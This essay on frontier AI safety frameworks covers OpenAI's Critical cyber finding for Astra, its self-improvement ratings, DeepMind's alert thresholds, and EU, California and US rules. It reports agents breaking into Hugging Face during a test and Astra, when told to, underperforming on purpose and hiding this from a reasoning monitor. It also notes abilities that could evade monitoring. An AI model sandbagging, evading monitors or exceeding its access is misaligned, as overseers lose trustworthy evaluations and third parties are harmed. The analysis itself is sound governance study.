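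### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI's next decision on cybersecurity shows that a developer can sometimes resolve the uncertainty. Under the company's framework, a system reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

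OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a system still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the system as an agent, including in training.

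Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the consequences of this security incident and an earlier one. In the earlier incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI had since paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is stricter about uncertainty than most release decisions, because the activity stops unless someone can show that it is safe.

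On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, was weak evidence. The test asks systems to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and Astra had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one and used that.

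OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Company experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. The threshold requires the system to work without human help, so the experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours, and it broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

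These attacks have no answer key or maximum score, so they could show something that a saturated test could not. Whether Astra had reached the threshold was still a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation. The threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, but OpenAI's experts described attacks on two. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

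OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Safety Advisory Group had advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership agreed. In tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

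The weakness of this process is that the framework doesn't define which safeguards are good enough for a Critical system. OpenAI set that standard and judged that it had met it within four weeks of its first warning. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect the abilities of future systems. It did not specify whether the thresholds would move.

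### OpenAI and AI self-improvement

The framework's third category is AI self-improvement. A system is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

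OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in September. The main tests included 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The system scored 78%, which corresponds to 32 bugs. This was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI had already dropped two older tests, one because systems were saturating it and the other because some of its problems were impossible to solve.

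A rating of "below High" relies on the system having tried its best, and OpenAI's results raise doubts about whether OpenAI could tell if it hadn't. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if the system attempted it. The system was following instructions in that experiment, so the result is evidence that it can hide underperformance, but not that it did so in the self-improvement tests. Even so, a developer can no longer support the rating by saying that its monitors found nothing.

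The rating changed with the next Astra release, 75 days later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, is rated High, while its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol is below that level. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.6-fold in 75 days, so any safety margin smaller than that would have run out between the two releases.

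OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers check the decision, because a company that has named the deciding tests cannot easily switch to whichever results look best. It would help more if OpenAI named those tests, and the deciding scores, before it had the results.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the company should not make this decision at all, and criticizes it for never defining "superhuman research-scientist". In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only category of dangerous capability without an outside evaluator. The GPT-6 Astra card includes outside tests by SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity, but only OpenAI's own tests for self-improvement. The reason may be that an outside evaluator would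 need access to confidential research to do much better, but that does not make the company's own rating easier to trust.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a system could cause severe harm without further safeguards. To allow for uncertainty, the company sets an alert threshold on its tests below each critical level. The gap between the two is a safety margin, because a system that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a system reaches a critical level, as part of normal development.

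A system reaches Google DeepMind's critical level for cybersecurity if it can help with high-impact attacks in ways that would add expected harm on a severe scale. In 2025, the company reported for the first time that a system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had reached the lower alert threshold. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges on the original cybersecurity test, leaving that test nearly saturated. It completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish on a harder test that Google DeepMind had prepared, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also between the alert threshold and the critical level in 2026.

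As with any harder test, a model's failure is reassuring only if a system at the critical level would pass, and that level is an estimate. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

An alert is also less informative if it stays on. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind's systems remained between the alert threshold and the critical level for cybersecurity, while measured AI abilities were doubling every few months. Either the company had set the alert threshold very low, or its staff found it hard to say what would count as reaching the critical level. A low threshold would be harmless, but the second explanation would mean that the alert was an early warning of an event that staff had not clearly defined.

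In April 2026, version 3.1 of the framework added thresholds called tracked capability levels in some areas. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a system's ability to avoid oversight and understand its own circumstances. The paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so the company decides when to involve them unless a law does.

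### How the responses differ

These cases amount to five ways of acting on a threshold that tests cannot settle. Each answers one question and leaves another open:

| Response | Example | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary safeguards | Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent | Which safeguards apply now | What evidence would end them |
| Lower trigger | Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | When to start preparing | Whether a system has reached the critical level |
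| Expert judgement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether to release despite saturated tests | Whether the experts are right |
| Redefined threshold | Anthropic's AI research threshold | Which danger the company should measure | Whether outsiders can measure it |
| Outside review | Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Whether independent testers agree | What they could not see or try |

Precautionary safeguards have worked best where they were narrow. Safeguards for biology block a small set of topics, and most users never notice them. AI research has no such filter, because the dangerous activity is the same work that developers want the system to do. That probably explains why both Anthropic and OpenAI treated the biology threshold as met on weak evidence but relied on surveys or their own tests to conclude that their systems were below the research threshold. The research ratings also warrant more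 suspicion, since a company loses more by rating a system too high when no narrow filter is available.

Outside review reduces this conflict of interest only as far as the reviewers' access allows. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the system as an agent, so it made no claim about how well monitors would work overall.

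### What the EU and California require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a safety margin by rule. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done so. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk for their systems and explain at which tier a risk becomes unacceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

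- abilities may improve after the assessment,
- tests may fail to draw out a system's best performance,
- people or systems may get around the safeguards.

A signatory may go ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable with this margin included. This puts the burden on the developer, which may not go ahead if it cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable. However, the Code requires only that the margin be appropriate, without specifying its size, and the developer makes the first assessment. The EU's AI Office can then examine the developer's reasoning.

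The Code also requires at least one tier that the system has not reached. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cyberattacks, and its Preparedness Framework has no higher level, so the company needs a further tier and some way of showing that its systems are below it. In May, more than three months before that finding, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the EU Code and California's law.

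The Code also requires developers to use outside evaluators, unless the system is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter for AI research, where few people outside the companies have the necessary knowledge.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they decide whether safeguards are adequate, and how they use outside evaluators. With each new frontier system, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and results. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their systems.

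SB 53 does not set the thresholds, require a margin or specify what a developer must do when a test is saturated. A company could lawfully adopt a framework that lets it release any system that nobody has shown to be dangerous. But if it publishes a stricter rule, breaking that rule can cost it up to $1 million per violation, which is why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of OpenAI's own framework. These penalties give companies a reason to write vague rules. Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days.

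The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An official could therefore later check a judgement that was redacted from the public version.

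### The burden of proof in the US proposals

No federal law requires a developer to show that a frontier system is below a dangerous threshold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous systems. None would override stricter state laws.

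The proposals differ in what happens if nobody can tell whether a system is dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced system. An inconclusive test would leave the developer without approval, so this bill comes closest to placing the burden of proof on the developer. How much the burden shifts would depend on the standard for approval. If the regulator had to approve every system that it could not prove dangerous, the regulator would carry the burden.

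Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a system, but it would have to act first, and a saturated test would give it little evidence for doing so. In uncertain cases, systems would therefore tend to be released.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give them some of the evidence that outside reviewers now lack. It would also make developers liable when unintended actions by their systems harm third parties. Nobody would have to settle in advance whether a system has crossed a threshold, because a developer that guesses wrong would pay for the harm. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the best time horizon kept doubling at the latest rate METR has measured, it would grow 32-fold in that time.
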